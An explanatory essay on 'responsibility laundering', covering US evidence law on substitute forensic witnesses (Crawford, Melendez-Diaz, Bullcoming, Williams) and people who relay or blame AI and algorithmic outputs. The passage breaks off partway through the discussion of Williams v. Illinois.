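# Responsibility laundering when people pass on conclusions produced by machines

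## Experts, hearsay and the right to question a witness

Responsibility laundering is presenting a conclusion through a person or a machine so that nobody available for questioning answers for the work behind it. It can happen whenever someone signs, forwards or reads out a result that a colleague, contractor or software produced. American criminal courts restrict one human version of it by generally barring prosecutors from presenting an absent forensic analyst's findings to a jury through a substitute who took no part in the work. This restriction draws on the hearsay rule, the rules on expert opinion, and a criminal defendant's constitutional right to confront the prosecution's witnesses.

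### The powder example

Suppose police find a bag of white powder in a man's car and the state charges him with possessing cocaine. Analyst A at the state laboratory tests the powder and writes a report identifying it as cocaine. A leaves the laboratory before the trial, and the prosecutor instead calls B, a chemist who never handled the powder. B reads A's report and tells the jury that the powder is cocaine.

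A, who did the analysis, is the producer, and B, who presents it, is the relayer. The jurors are the audience, and they have to decide how far to believe A's conclusion when only B is in front of them. B's degrees, years of lab work and calm manner lend weight to a result that A reached. The defence lawyer may question B for as long as the judge allows, but B knows only what A wrote down about what happened to this particular powder.

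The facts are ordinary. Brandon Sharp's *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams* opens with nearly the same case, in which the trial starts two years after the test, the analyst has left the laboratory, and her supervisor testifies from her notes and report.

### Hearsay

The oldest obstacle to using A's report is the rule against hearsay. Rule 801 in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), the official print of the rules for federal courts, defines hearsay in substance as a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Rule 802 keeps hearsay out unless a statute or another rule lets it in. A "statement" for this purpose is an assertion by a person, which matters when the producer is a machine.

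Whether a document is hearsay depends on what a party uses it to prove. If the prosecutor offers A's report to prove that the powder is cocaine, the report is hearsay. If the only dispute is whether the laboratory completed a report, it is not hearsay, because it proves that point even if A got the chemistry wrong.

Rule 803 alone has more than twenty exceptions to the hearsay rule, including words blurted out under the stress of a startling event, a patient's account of symptoms to a doctor, and routine business records. Rule 804 adds several that apply only when the speaker is unavailable, such as a dying person's account of what caused the death. These exceptions depend largely on trustworthiness. A court excludes a business record, for instance, if the opponent shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

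The hearsay rule can treat a speaker's earlier statements differently if the speaker comes to court and takes questions. In April, Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent Congress an amendment, effective December 1, 2026, on earlier statements that contradict a witness's testimony. Under the amendment, such a statement is not hearsay if the witness testifies and the other side can cross-examine the witness about it. The older text also required the witness to have made the statement under penalty of perjury at a trial, deposition or similar proceeding.

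### What cross-examination can expose

Cross-examination is the questioning of a witness by the side that did not call them. The lawyer may normally ask leading questions, which suggest their own answers, and may ask about anything that bears on the testimony or the witness's credibility. Justia's *Confrontation*, an annotated guide to the Sixth Amendment, says such questioning can cast doubt on the apparent meaning of a statement and on the speaker's sincerity, perception or memory.

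All of these matter for a one-word finding like "cocaine". The analyst might have meant that a confirmatory test identified the molecule, or only that a quick colour test, which some other substances also trigger, came up positive. She might have skipped a step and written it up anyway, or picked up the wrong vial. She might remember nothing about this powder and be relying on her usual routine. A technical witness can also be questioned about the method, even if she used it properly, including how often it gives a false positive, which compounds it cannot tell apart, and what the laboratory does when two runs disagree.

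B can discuss the method as well as A could, and a good cross-examiner may get useful admissions from him, such as that a dirty instrument would ruin the result. But if asked whether A cleaned the instrument that morning, he can only say that she recorded doing so or that he does not know. Kailyn Stone, in *Smith v. Arizona*, makes this point about real substitute experts, writing that a defence lawyer who questions one probably cannot find out whether the laboratory followed its protocols or had problems that made its tests inaccurate.

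The record sometimes shows what questioning a witness might have brought out. In *Crawford v. Washington*, Justice Antonin Scalia (2004) discussed a woman's taped statement to police about a stabbing. The trial judge had accepted it as reliable partly because she was an eyewitness and partly because he considered the officers who questioned her neutral. But she had also told the police that she shut her eyes during part of the fight and was "in shock". She was in custody and a potential suspect herself, and the police had told her that her release depended on how the investigation went. Scalia wrote that the officers' motives did not show how she saw her situation, which only cross-examination could reveal.

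### Why experts may give opinions

Rule 602 requires ordinary witnesses to have personal knowledge of what they testify about, and Rule 701 limits their opinions to ones that rest on their own perception, help the jury and need no specialised knowledge. An officer who found a bag of white powder may describe the powder, but may not offer a chemical analysis of it. The drafters amended Rule 701 in 2000 to stop lawyers from evading the reliability requirements for expert testimony by presenting "an expert in lay witness clothing", according to their note printed in the U.S. Code (2011).

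Experts have more room because jurors often cannot draw the necessary inference themselves. A printout from a laboratory instrument means little to someone who has never read one. Rule 702 therefore allows a witness with suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education to give an opinion, on conditions that the side calling the expert has to meet. It must show the judge that, more likely than not:

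- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The judge's role in this is fairly recent. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges gatekeepers against unreliable expert testimony. It confirmed in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) that this duty covers every kind of expert, as the drafters' notes in the U.S. Code (2023) record. Some lower courts continued to leave weaknesses in an expert's method for the jury to weigh. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, by the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra (2024), describes how the latest revision rejected that approach by emphasising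 the more-likely-than-not standard.

Rule 703 deals with basis evidence, the facts, data or reports on which an expert rests an opinion. Experts may use what they observed and what others told them. This material need not be admissible if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. The treatise section *§ 25.04 Opinion Based on Nonrecord Facts* points out that physicians often reach a diagnosis from radiology and toxicology reports, and the rule's drafters wanted experts to be able to work the same way in court.

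An expert may therefore base an opinion on hearsay but has much less freedom to repeat that hearsay in court. The side that called the expert may disclose otherwise inadmissible material to jurors only if its value in helping them evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. Jurors might otherwise treat the hearsay itself as proof. In a memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, Liesa Richter describes this limit as a way to keep experts from acting as conduits for inadmissible information. She adds that an expert who has only an absent colleague's final opinion to pass on has no independent opinion based on sufficient facts. She reads Rules 702 and 703 as already excluding such testimony.

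Whether B can give his opinion depends on what he did with A's file. If he studied her raw instrument data and interpreted it himself, Rule 703 may well let him testify to his view. If he read the word "cocaine" at the foot of the report and repeated it, he has no opinion of his own to give. Jurors may find it hard to tell which he did, because Rule 705 lets an expert state an opinion without first setting out the data behind it. The defence can demand the data on cross-examination. If it does not, the limit on disclosure may mean that the jurors hear B's conclusion without learning how much of it came from A.

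### The Confrontation Clause and *Crawford*

In criminal trials, the Sixth Amendment to the Constitution also gives the accused the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him", a provision lawyers call the Confrontation Clause. The text doesn't define "witnesses", which could mean only the people who testify at the trial or everyone whose statements the prosecution uses there. The Supreme Court gave the modern answer in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the case of the taped statement.

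Michael Crawford stabbed a man named Kenneth Lee in 1999, after Lee allegedly tried to rape Crawford's wife, Sylvia. Crawford claimed self-defence and told police he thought Lee had pulled something out first, though he was not sure. But Sylvia described Lee with open hands and said she had seen nothing in them. The state's marital privilege kept her from testifying at the trial, so the prosecutor played a recording of her account, and the jury convicted Crawford of assault.

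Under the governing precedent, *Ohio v. Roberts* (1980), a court could admit an absent witness's statement if it carried adequate signs of reliability. The trial judge found Sylvia's statement trustworthy, but Washington's Court of Appeals applied a nine-factor test and found that it was not. Washington's Supreme Court reinstated the conviction, reasoning that the spouses' statements interlocked, in part because both left it unclear when, if ever, Lee had held a weapon.

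The U.S. Supreme Court reversed unanimously, and seven of the nine justices, in an opinion by Scalia, replaced the reliability test. Scalia looked to English legal history. In 1603 a jury convicted Sir Walter Raleigh of treason after hearing out-of-court accusations by his alleged accomplice, Lord Cobham. Raleigh argued that Cobham had lied to win the King's favour and demanded that the judges bring Cobham to court, but they refused. By 1696 the Court of King's Bench was excluding even a dead witness's pretrial examination if the defendant had had no chance to cross-examine the witness. Scalia concluded that the framers of the Sixth Amendment had adopted this requirement of a chance to cross-examine.

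*Crawford* therefore bars the prosecution from using an absent witness's testimonial statement to prove what it asserts, unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier opportunity to cross-examine them. A judge's confidence in the statement is not enough, because the Clause, as Scalia read it, requires reliability to be assessed by "testing in the crucible of cross-examination". He compared skipping confrontation for obviously reliable testimony to skipping a jury trial for an obviously guilty defendant. He also cited evidence of how judges had used their discretion. In 1999 several justices had thought it "highly unlikely" that accomplices' confessions implicating the accused could pass the *Roberts* test, but a later survey found that appellate courts had admitted accomplices' statements to the authorities in 25 of 70 cases.

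The bar covers only testimonial statements, a term that, as Sharp notes, the Court has never fully defined. The Court first held that it includes at least police interrogations and earlier testimony, and quoted a broader formula covering statements that an objective witness would expect to be available for a later trial. In *Davis v. Washington* (2006) it began asking whether a statement's primary purpose was to serve a criminal prosecution. A casual remark to an acquaintance is not testimonial. The Clause also permits earlier statements by someone who appears for cross-examination, and statements that the prosecution offers for a purpose other than proving them true. Prosecutors often relied on the second exception, arguing that an expert like B mentions A's findings only to explain his own opinion, until the Supreme Court took up the argument in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024).

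If A's report is testimonial, her departure does not help the prosecutor much, because changing jobs does not make a witness unavailable. Under Rule 804, the test in the hearsay rules, a witness is unavailable if she is dead or too ill, refuses to testify, cannot remember, is excused by a privilege, or cannot be brought to court by legal process or other reasonable means. The prosecutor can ordinarily still summon A. If she has died, the court must still exclude the report unless the defence had a chance to cross-examine her beforehand. The prosecutor's best course may then be to have the substitute test the material again, if any of it is left, as Stone recommends in such cases.

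The rule can deprive a court of accurate evidence because it excludes careful reports as well as careless ones. Its historical basis is also disputed. Sharp points to a 2025 statement by Justice Samuel Alito, who cited newer scholarship that casts doubt on whether the Clause codified a settled common-law right against a category of hearsay. The decision remains the law for now, though Gary Lawson, in *Confronting Crawford*, considers it quite possible that the Court will overrule it.

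### Criminal and civil cases

The Confrontation Clause protects the accused in "criminal prosecutions", and since *Pointer v. Texas* (1965) it has applied in state courts as well as federal ones. It therefore restricts only prosecutors. If a defendant calls an expert to repeat an absent analyst's findings, the government may be able to object under the hearsay rules, but it has no confrontation right to assert. Neither side in a civil suit has one either. The Federal Rules of Evidence, by contrast, govern both civil and criminal cases in the federal courts under Rule 1101, apart from certain proceedings such as sentencing and grand juries. The states have their own evidence rules.

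Suppose the powder turned up in an employee's desk, the employer dismissed him, and he is now suing in federal court. The employer calls B as a witness. The judge has to decide under Rule 702 whether B's opinion is reliable enough, and under Rule 703 whether chemists would reasonably rely on a report like A's. If the judge decides both questions in the employer's favour, B may testify even though the employee has never had a chance to question A. The report itself may also be easier to admit than in a criminal case. Rule 803(8) allows factual findings from a legally authorised investigation as evidence in a civil case unless something indicates that they are untrustworthy, but in a criminal case it allows them only against the government.

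## What responsibility laundering means

In the employee's lawsuit over the powder, the jury could hear the word "cocaine" from B while A, who ran the test, stays away. A's absence does not by itself make this responsibility laundering. Passing on a conclusion counts as laundering only when four conditions hold:

- The relayer presents a conclusion that another person or a machine produced.
- The audience relies on the conclusion and has a fair claim to know the reasons for it.
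- The presentation lends the conclusion a standing that does not come from the work behind it, such as the relayer's professional reputation or a machine's supposed neutrality.
- Nobody within the audience's reach explains the conclusion, meets objections to it and corrects any error, either because they cannot or because they will not.

B is not laundering responsibility if he interpreted A's raw data himself, because he can then explain the result. Nor is he if the employer also brings A to court, or if he tells the jury that he is only reading out a line from a report and cannot say whether it is right. B can launder responsibility even if he sincerely and correctly believes that the powder is cocaine.

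### The two directions

Laundering can work in two directions. People may trust a machine's conclusion because a person has vouched for it. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot whether a beam will hold a new roof, copies the answer into a report and stamps it. The homeowner trusts the answer because an engineer signed it, but the engineer never did the calculation. A person can also escape blame by attributing a decision to a machine. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant only that the system scored him too low, although people at the lender chose the system, set the cut-off and decided to follow the score.

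*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) describes a real case of the second kind. In 2012 the Houston Independent School District set out to dismiss its least effective teachers using EVAAS, a company's proprietary formula for estimating how much each teacher contributes to pupils' test results. In the first three years, the district pushed out between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated "ineffective". Teachers could not audit their scores, and the district said it would not correct an individual score because rerunning the analysis would cost money and might change everyone else's. The teachers sued, and a federal district court agreed with their due-process claim. The district argued that EVAAS reliably measures pupils' progress, but this did not explain why any particular teacher deserved to be dismissed.

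Blaming a machine may be easier when it seems like a person. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) argues that generative systems invite users to experience their output as though an agent with intentions had produced it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could exploit this by blaming failures on their AI "agent". A 2026 article on AIhub adds that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and deployed it. These are warnings about what could happen. The Houston case suggests that a machine doesn't have to seem human to be blamed, since EVAAS was a statistical formula with no personality.

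The same document can launder responsibility in both directions. The engineer's stamp reassures the homeowner before the work starts, and if the roof sags, the engineer may blame the chatbot.

### Which kind of responsibility disappears

Everyone knows who stamped the engineer's report, so in one sense responsibility for it is perfectly clear. Philosophers have a vocabulary for saying what is missing. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory of moral responsibility needs three separate conceptions. Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's later book of that name, sets out what each one evaluates:

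- Attributability concerns character. People admire or disdain someone for the commitments and cares that an action reveals.
- Answerability concerns judgement. People approve or disapprove of how someone weighed the reasons, and can ask why she did this instead of not doing it.
- Accountability concerns regard for others. People feel gratitude or anger at how someone treated them.

Take a doctor who forwards an AI system's diagnosis of pneumonia without examining it. The patient can still think her careless, which is a judgement of character, and can still resent her for it. What has gone is answerability for the diagnosis. The doctor can say why she trusted the software, but she cannot say why the answer is pneumonia and not heart failure, because she never weighed one against the other. *The Decision No One Authored*, a working paper on AI and responsibility, makes a similar observation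 about a recruiter who works with such a system. The firm can name her, but the evaluative work that would make it worthwhile to hold her responsible is absent. (The working paper calls her "attributable" in the looser sense that the outcome traces back to her.)

Shoemaker's three-way division is controversial. Smith's (2012) reply, also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, attributability is not a form of responsibility, and accountability is just answerability where someone has violated an obligation to others. Both philosophers would say that laundering removes answerability, but if Smith is right, it does more damage, because no other kind of responsibility for the conclusion remains.

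But Smith's answerability is openness, in principle, to a demand for justification, and an institution can keep people open to that demand by making a rule. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tells its reviewers that they are always responsible for the full content of their reviews. Under that rule, a reviewer who pastes in a chatbot's verdict still owes the authors an explanation, even though she has none to give. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, describes a more demanding kind of answerability, which requires being in a position to assert a work's conclusions and stand behind them as the product of reliable methods. Laundering removes answerability in this practical sense, though the formal duty to answer may remain.

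### Why honest reliance is not laundering

Nobody can justify everything they repeat, so a definition of responsibility laundering that included every borrowed conclusion would be useless. A shopkeeper who multiplies 37 by 24 on a calculator and quotes the answer deceives nobody. She can say which numbers she entered and why, and the customer can redo the calculation.

If the calculator is faulty, its maker is responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) explains how responsibility is usually divided. A manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, so the operator can predict and control it, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on. In his example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because exploding is not something people understand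 candles to do. This division fits a chatbot's answer to an open question poorly, because the user can't predict the answer from a specification.

Most readers could redo a calculator's arithmetic but not a textbook's experiments. But they can see who wrote the textbook, follow its arguments and sources, and read what critics say about it. A student who cites a textbook for the boiling point of ethanol shows the reader where to check the figure. If she copied the figure and claimed to have measured it, the reader would not know to check the textbook.

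Relying on colleagues is harder to defend, because their judgement is often neither predictable nor published. Levy points out that in much medical research no single author can vouch for the whole paper. One author may have devised the hypothesis and another analysed data without understanding the hypothesis well, yet the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks every author to be accountable for all aspects of the work. One remedy Levy considers is to make each author accountable only for their own contribution. A biologist who relies on a statistician would then not be laundering responsibility, because readers could put statistical questions to the statistician.

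As Levy's argument shows, no combination of authors can fully answer for some scientific models, because the models have grown over many years in ways nobody can now reconstruct. Under the four conditions, a paper that relies on such a model is not laundering responsibility if it openly says so, because readers can then discount the result. It comes close to laundering if it presents the model's output as though somebody had checked it from end to end.

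### Agency laundering and other neighbours

Agency laundering is the closest relative, and Rubel, Castro and Pham illustrate it with a fictional university department. The chair wants to abolish "phlogiston studies" but fears the wrath of the phlogistologists, so she hands the decision to a committee of people who she knows will abolish it. When the complaints come, she says that the committee decided. The definition that Rubel and colleagues draw from this has five parts, all of which the chair satisfies:

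1. She is morally responsible for some domain, here the curriculum.
2. She ensures that some process, person or entity has a causal role in it.
3. She ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what that process, person or entity does.
4. She thereby obscures the extent of her own causal role.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for events for which she is responsible.

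The fifth part distinguishes her from a chair who hands over the same decision and foresees the same result, but does so because she believes in governing the department democratically. The second chair owes her colleagues only an explanation of why she set up a committee, and she can give it honestly.

Agency laundering overlaps heavily with the second direction of responsibility laundering, in which a decision-maker hides behind a machine, but agency laundering and responsibility laundering are not identical. Although the chair conceals her reasons in the phlogiston case, the committee's members can still explain their votes, so somebody answers for the conclusion. In the first direction, where a machine's conclusion gains credibility from the person who relays it, that person may have no decision of her own to hide. She may just have passed on something she did not understand.

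A moral crumple zone has almost the opposite effect on blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. One of her main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this explanation left out the control room's designers and the managers who had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

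A person in a crumple zone is held responsible for more than she controlled, while someone who blames the software for her own decision avoids responsibility for something she did control. The two often occur together because an organisation that deflects questions from its managers has to direct them to someone else, and the person named on the document is the easiest to find.

In a responsibility gap, by contrast, there is supposedly nobody to blame. Matthias argued that people can justly be held responsible only for what they can control, and that nobody can control machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He imagined a Mars rover that learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to do so, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience gained on Mars.

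Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that autonomous AI does not cause one. Laundering can occur either way, because it happens when somebody ought to answer and nobody does. Claiming that a gap exists can itself be a way to launder responsibility. Rubel and colleagues consider a manufacturer that sells a toy robot that learns, without fully testing whether it might knock over a toddler. If the robot injures a child and the company replies that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the injury, the company diverts attention from its decision to sell the robot.

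Ghostwriting hides who wrote the words, but the named author may still be able to defend them. A senator who reads out an aide's speech can take questions on it if she understands and believes it. Levy cites the philosopher Quill Kukla's observation that a ghostwriter of a scientific paper can sometimes take responsibility for it at least as well as the real authors could have. Ghostwriting becomes laundering only when the named author cannot answer for the content and the actual writer cannot be reached.

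### Three proposals from 2026

Generative AI has made it easy for people to produce finished-looking work that they do not understand, and several writers proposed new terms for the problem in 2026. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, defines "confidence laundering" as using the trust that audiences place in polished output to repackage weak evidence as rigorous. In her hypothetical example, two analysts use the same data on a health programme. One shows a table of average costs before and after the programme, which everyone can see is only descriptive. The other asks an AI system for a "difference-in-differences" analysis, which compares the change in one group with the change in another and is valid only if the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. The system returns a coefficient, confidence intervals, a chart and a paragraph reporting statistically significant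 savings. A board would find the second analysis more convincing, even though the data support it no better than the first.

In another of Ashton's examples, thirty school districts adopt a reading programme in the same year that the state changes its reading test. An AI system finds a significant jump in scores and includes the standard statistical checks, but these don't reveal that the jump comes from the new test. The analyst typically believes that the method is sound. Ashton therefore distinguishes confidence laundering from p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report the best one, and from HARKing, in which they invent the hypothesis after seeing the results. Her examples are composites, so they illustrate how the mechanism works but not how common it is.

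Peer review provides a larger and better documented case. In March, ICML rejected 497 papers without further review, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of its reviewers had broken the conference's rules on language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that these were "reciprocal" reviewers, researchers who had submitted papers of their own, and that the conference rejected those papers as punishment. Each reviewer had worked under one of two policies. One prohibited language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them for understanding a paper and polishing prose but limited how much critical judgement they could delegate.

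Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that the conference was checking for the wrong thing. Its hidden prompts could reveal that a model had been involved in a review, but not which parts the reviewer had handed over or whether the reviewer could defend them. Ye calls the underlying problem "unowned judgment", meaning an evaluation, claim or decision that AI has shaped and that is used in consequential work with no person or institution accountable for its consequences. Ye proposes identifying the judgements that matter most, such as whether a paper is novel and whether to accept it, and requiring that someone be able to explain each one, respond to challenges and take charge of corrections.

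That criticism is only partly fair to ICML. A conference cannot easily question thousands of reviewers about their reasoning, and an enforceable ban may be worth having even if it catches some harmless use. Ye's position paper does not test the alternative, but it identifies a drawback of policing AI use. In interviews at Chinese newsrooms that Ye cites, journalists were reluctant to discuss their AI use with colleagues, who might take it for laziness or weak editing. People who expect to lose credit for disclosing AI use have a reason to hide how they worked, including any careful checking they did.

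Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that a responsible author should have "authorial warrant", the capacity to understand, justify and defend the claims within their contribution. The practical test is whether they can reconstruct the reasoning without offering "the model said so" as sufficient justification. They need not be able to produce the result from scratch. An author who could not have written a piece of code might still test it, compare it with alternatives and explain why it suits the problem.

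Mirończuk's standard applies to each claim separately and depends on how the author used the output. Asking a model for a list of possible references is routine delegation if the author then reads and assesses each one. It becomes cognitive delegation, which calls for much closer checking, if the author relies on the list to decide which sources count. A disclosure statement may look identical in both cases. Disclosure is also rare. Mirończuk cites a study by He and Bu in which roughly 70% of journals had policies on AI, but only about 0.1% of the papers examined since 2023 disclosed any use.

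A relayer who has warrant for a conclusion does not launder responsibility, because she can answer for the conclusion. Even without warrant, she may still be innocent of laundering if she sends her audience to somebody who has it, as the student does by citing the textbook.

### Hard cases

Suppose a reviewer states in her report that she used a chatbot, and recommends rejecting a paper because its method is not new. The authors ask which earlier paper contains the method, and she cannot say. She has complied with a disclosure rule like the one at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, which requires reviewers to declare such use and holds them responsible for the output. But she has still laundered the verdict, because the conference counts her score as an expert's judgement and nobody can defend it to the authors. If she also told the organisers that she could not assess the method's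 novelty and that they should disregard that objection, she would no longer be laundering the verdict, and her review would be honest but of little use.

A second reviewer hides his use of a chatbot but has read the paper closely, checked every criticism against the text and can defend them all. He has not laundered responsibility, but if he agreed to the policy that bans language models, he has broken his word, and the conference may reasonably punish him for that.

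The reviewer can argue for his verdict, but people can invent good reasons for a conclusion they have already accepted. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge consulted a risk score from a program called COMPAS before sentencing a defendant. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had cited independent factors that supported it. Rubel and colleagues think that this avoided agency laundering, but concede that the judge might have been rationalising the program's answer. The reviewer's ability to argue for his verdict is therefore weaker evidence than a record of him rejecting some of the chatbot's criticisms after checking them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that record more valuable. Because he hides his use of the chatbot, the authors can't ask for the record.

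The third case concerns a junior employee whose manager orders her to sign an AI-written risk assessment by five o'clock. She has no access to the data and no time to check it. If the client later asks about the assessment and gets only her signature in reply, nobody has answered for the conclusion, so this is laundering. The manager does the laundering, using the employee as the department chair used her committee. The employee had little knowledge and few acceptable alternatives, which reduces her responsibility on Matthias's account of control, and if the client blames her alone, she is in Elish's crumple zone. She still owes an explanation of why she signed, and she might have added a note saying that she had not checked the analysis. If the manager steps forward and can explain the assessment, nobody has laundered anything, although the firm put the wrong name on the document.

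## The surrogate-analyst cases, from Melendez-Diaz to Smith v. Arizona

The client in that last example cannot make the manager step forward, but a defendant in an American criminal trial can often insist that the prosecution produce the person who did the work. In four cases between 2009 and 2024, the Supreme Court worked out how this right applies to forensic laboratories. Nobody from the laboratory testified in the first case, and in the other three the prosecution called an expert to relay results somebody else produced.

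### Melendez-Diaz: certificates without a witness

Massachusetts charged Luis Melendez-Diaz with distributing cocaine and with trafficking between 14 and 28 grams of it. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary of the decision, *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the prosecution put the seized bags into evidence along with three "certificates of analysis". The certificates gave the bags' weight and identified the contents as cocaine, the two facts that the trafficking charge depended on. The analysts had sworn to the certificates before a notary, but none came to court.

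The Court held, five to four, that this violated the Confrontation Clause. Justice Scalia, who had written *Crawford*, wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Stevens, Souter, Thomas and Ginsburg, and treated the case as a "straightforward application" of the earlier decision. Under Massachusetts law, the sole purpose of the analysts' certificates was to serve as evidence, and the prosecution used them to prove that the powder was cocaine. The analysts were therefore witnesses against Melendez-Diaz, and he had a right to question them.

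Massachusetts argued that neutral scientific testing deserved a different rule. Scalia replied that laboratory tests are not immune from manipulation or mistakes, as Justice Elena Kagan later recounted in her majority opinion in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). A defence lawyer could have asked the analysts which tests they ran, how often those tests go wrong and whether they had the skill to interpret the results. It didn't matter that Melendez-Diaz could have summoned the analysts himself, because the prosecution has to present its own witnesses, and a defendant who had to call them would bear the consequences if they failed to turn up.

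Scalia did not require testimony from everyone who handled the evidence, and he said that medical reports written for a patient's treatment would not be testimonial. He also approved of laws under which a defendant who has been notified that the prosecution will use a report loses the right to confront the analyst if he does not assert it in time. Justice Thomas supplied the fifth vote for a narrower reason, that the certificates were plainly affidavits. Justice Kennedy, dissenting with Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Breyer and Alito, warned that the ruling had "vast potential to disrupt criminal procedures".

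### Bullcoming: a colleague from the same laboratory

New Mexico called another analyst instead of the one who had tested the sample in a drink-driving case that reached the Supreme Court two years later. In August 2005 Donald Bullcoming drove into the back of a pickup truck, and the other driver smelled alcohol on his breath. Bullcoming refused a breath test, so the police obtained a warrant for a blood sample. Curtis Caylor, an analyst at the state laboratory, certified that the blood contained 0.21 grams of alcohol per hundred millilitres, above the 0.16 threshold for the aggravated offence.

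On the day of the trial, the prosecution announced that Caylor would not testify, because he had recently gone on unpaid leave for a reason it did not reveal. The prosecution called his colleague Gerasimos Razatos, who knew the testing machine and the laboratory's procedures but had not taken part in the test or watched it. The judge admitted Caylor's report as a business record, and the jury convicted Bullcoming.

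New Mexico's Supreme Court accepted that the report was testimonial but upheld the conviction. It considered Caylor "a mere scrivener" who had copied a number from a gas chromatograph, a machine that separates a mixture and measures its components. The court reasoned that Bullcoming could not cross-examine the machine but could ask Razatos how it worked.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011). Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, pointed out that Caylor had certified not just a number but also several things the printout did not show. He had affirmed that the blood arrived with its seal unbroken, that the sample and report numbers matched, and that he had followed a set procedure. By leaving the "remarks" section blank, he had also represented that nothing had happened to affect the result.

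Ginsburg cited a legal manual's estimate that 93% of errors in laboratory blood-alcohol tests are human errors made before or after the machine does its analysis. One Colorado laboratory produced at least 206 flawed readings over three years because an analyst added the wrong amount of a chemical the machine needs for its measurements. Even copying down a number involves an observation that somebody has to vouch for. Ginsburg argued that if one police officer reads a speed off a radar gun, a second officer cannot testify to that speed merely because he understands radar guns.

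Razatos could not say what Caylor had seen or done, or expose any "lapses or lies" by him. He admitted at trial that nobody can know whether an analyst followed the protocol unless they watched the analysis. He also did not know why Caylor was on leave, although the reason might have cast doubt on Caylor's competence or honesty. Ginsburg conceded that Caylor probably would not have remembered one blood test among so many, but if he had testified, the jury could still have judged his skill, care and truthfulness from his answers.

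She also rejected the idea that questioning a substitute is enough if the trial is fair overall. The Sixth Amendment also gives defendants a right to a lawyer of their choice, and a court that wrongly denies it cannot excuse the error by showing that the replacement performed well.

Kennedy, again writing for the four dissenters, called Caylor's appearance "a hollow formality". The laboratory tested samples in batches of 40 to 60 and identified them by computer-generated numbers, which it linked to names only after testing. As many as seven analysts might work on one sample, and the machine sometimes ran after everybody had gone home. The procedures Kennedy described make it unlikely that an analyst would falsify a particular suspect's result. They protect less against ordinary mistakes, since hiding the names would not have stopped the Colorado analyst from using the wrong amount of a chemical.

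The justices also disagreed about the burden of requiring analysts to testify. Kennedy reported that subpoenas for New Mexico's analysts in impaired-driving cases had risen by 71% between 2008 and 2010. Ginsburg replied, in a part of her opinion that only Scalia joined, that a subpoena does not always lead to testimony. In Michigan, roughly 1% of tests led to testimony by analysts in 2010, up from 0.7% in 2006. She added that New Mexico had to preserve blood samples, so Razatos could have retested Bullcoming's blood and testified to his own result.

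Justice Sotomayor joined most of the majority opinion but listed four situations that it did not settle:

- The state shows that the report had another main purpose, such as medical treatment.
- The witness is a supervisor or reviewer with some personal connection to the test.
- The witness gives an independent opinion about a report that is not itself in evidence.
- The state offers only the raw output of a machine.

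### Williams: five votes for the argument and a lost appeal

A version of the third situation reached the Court the next year. Illinois police had sent swabs from a rape victim, L.J., to a private laboratory called Cellmark, which returned a DNA profile. Sandra Lambatos, a state analyst, searched a police database and found that the profile matched that of Sandy Williams, whom police had arrested before. Williams chose to be tried by a judge instead of a jury. At the trial, L.J. identified him as her attacker and Lambatos testified about the match, but nobody from Cellmark testified.

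Lambatos could defend her own comparison of the two profiles, but she relied entirely on Cellmark when she told the court that one of them came from L.J.'s swabs. She did not know which sample Cellmark had used, and if it was a different one, the match proved nothing about the rape. The Illinois Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the conviction, reasoning that she had mentioned Cellmark's finding only to explain the basis of her opinion.

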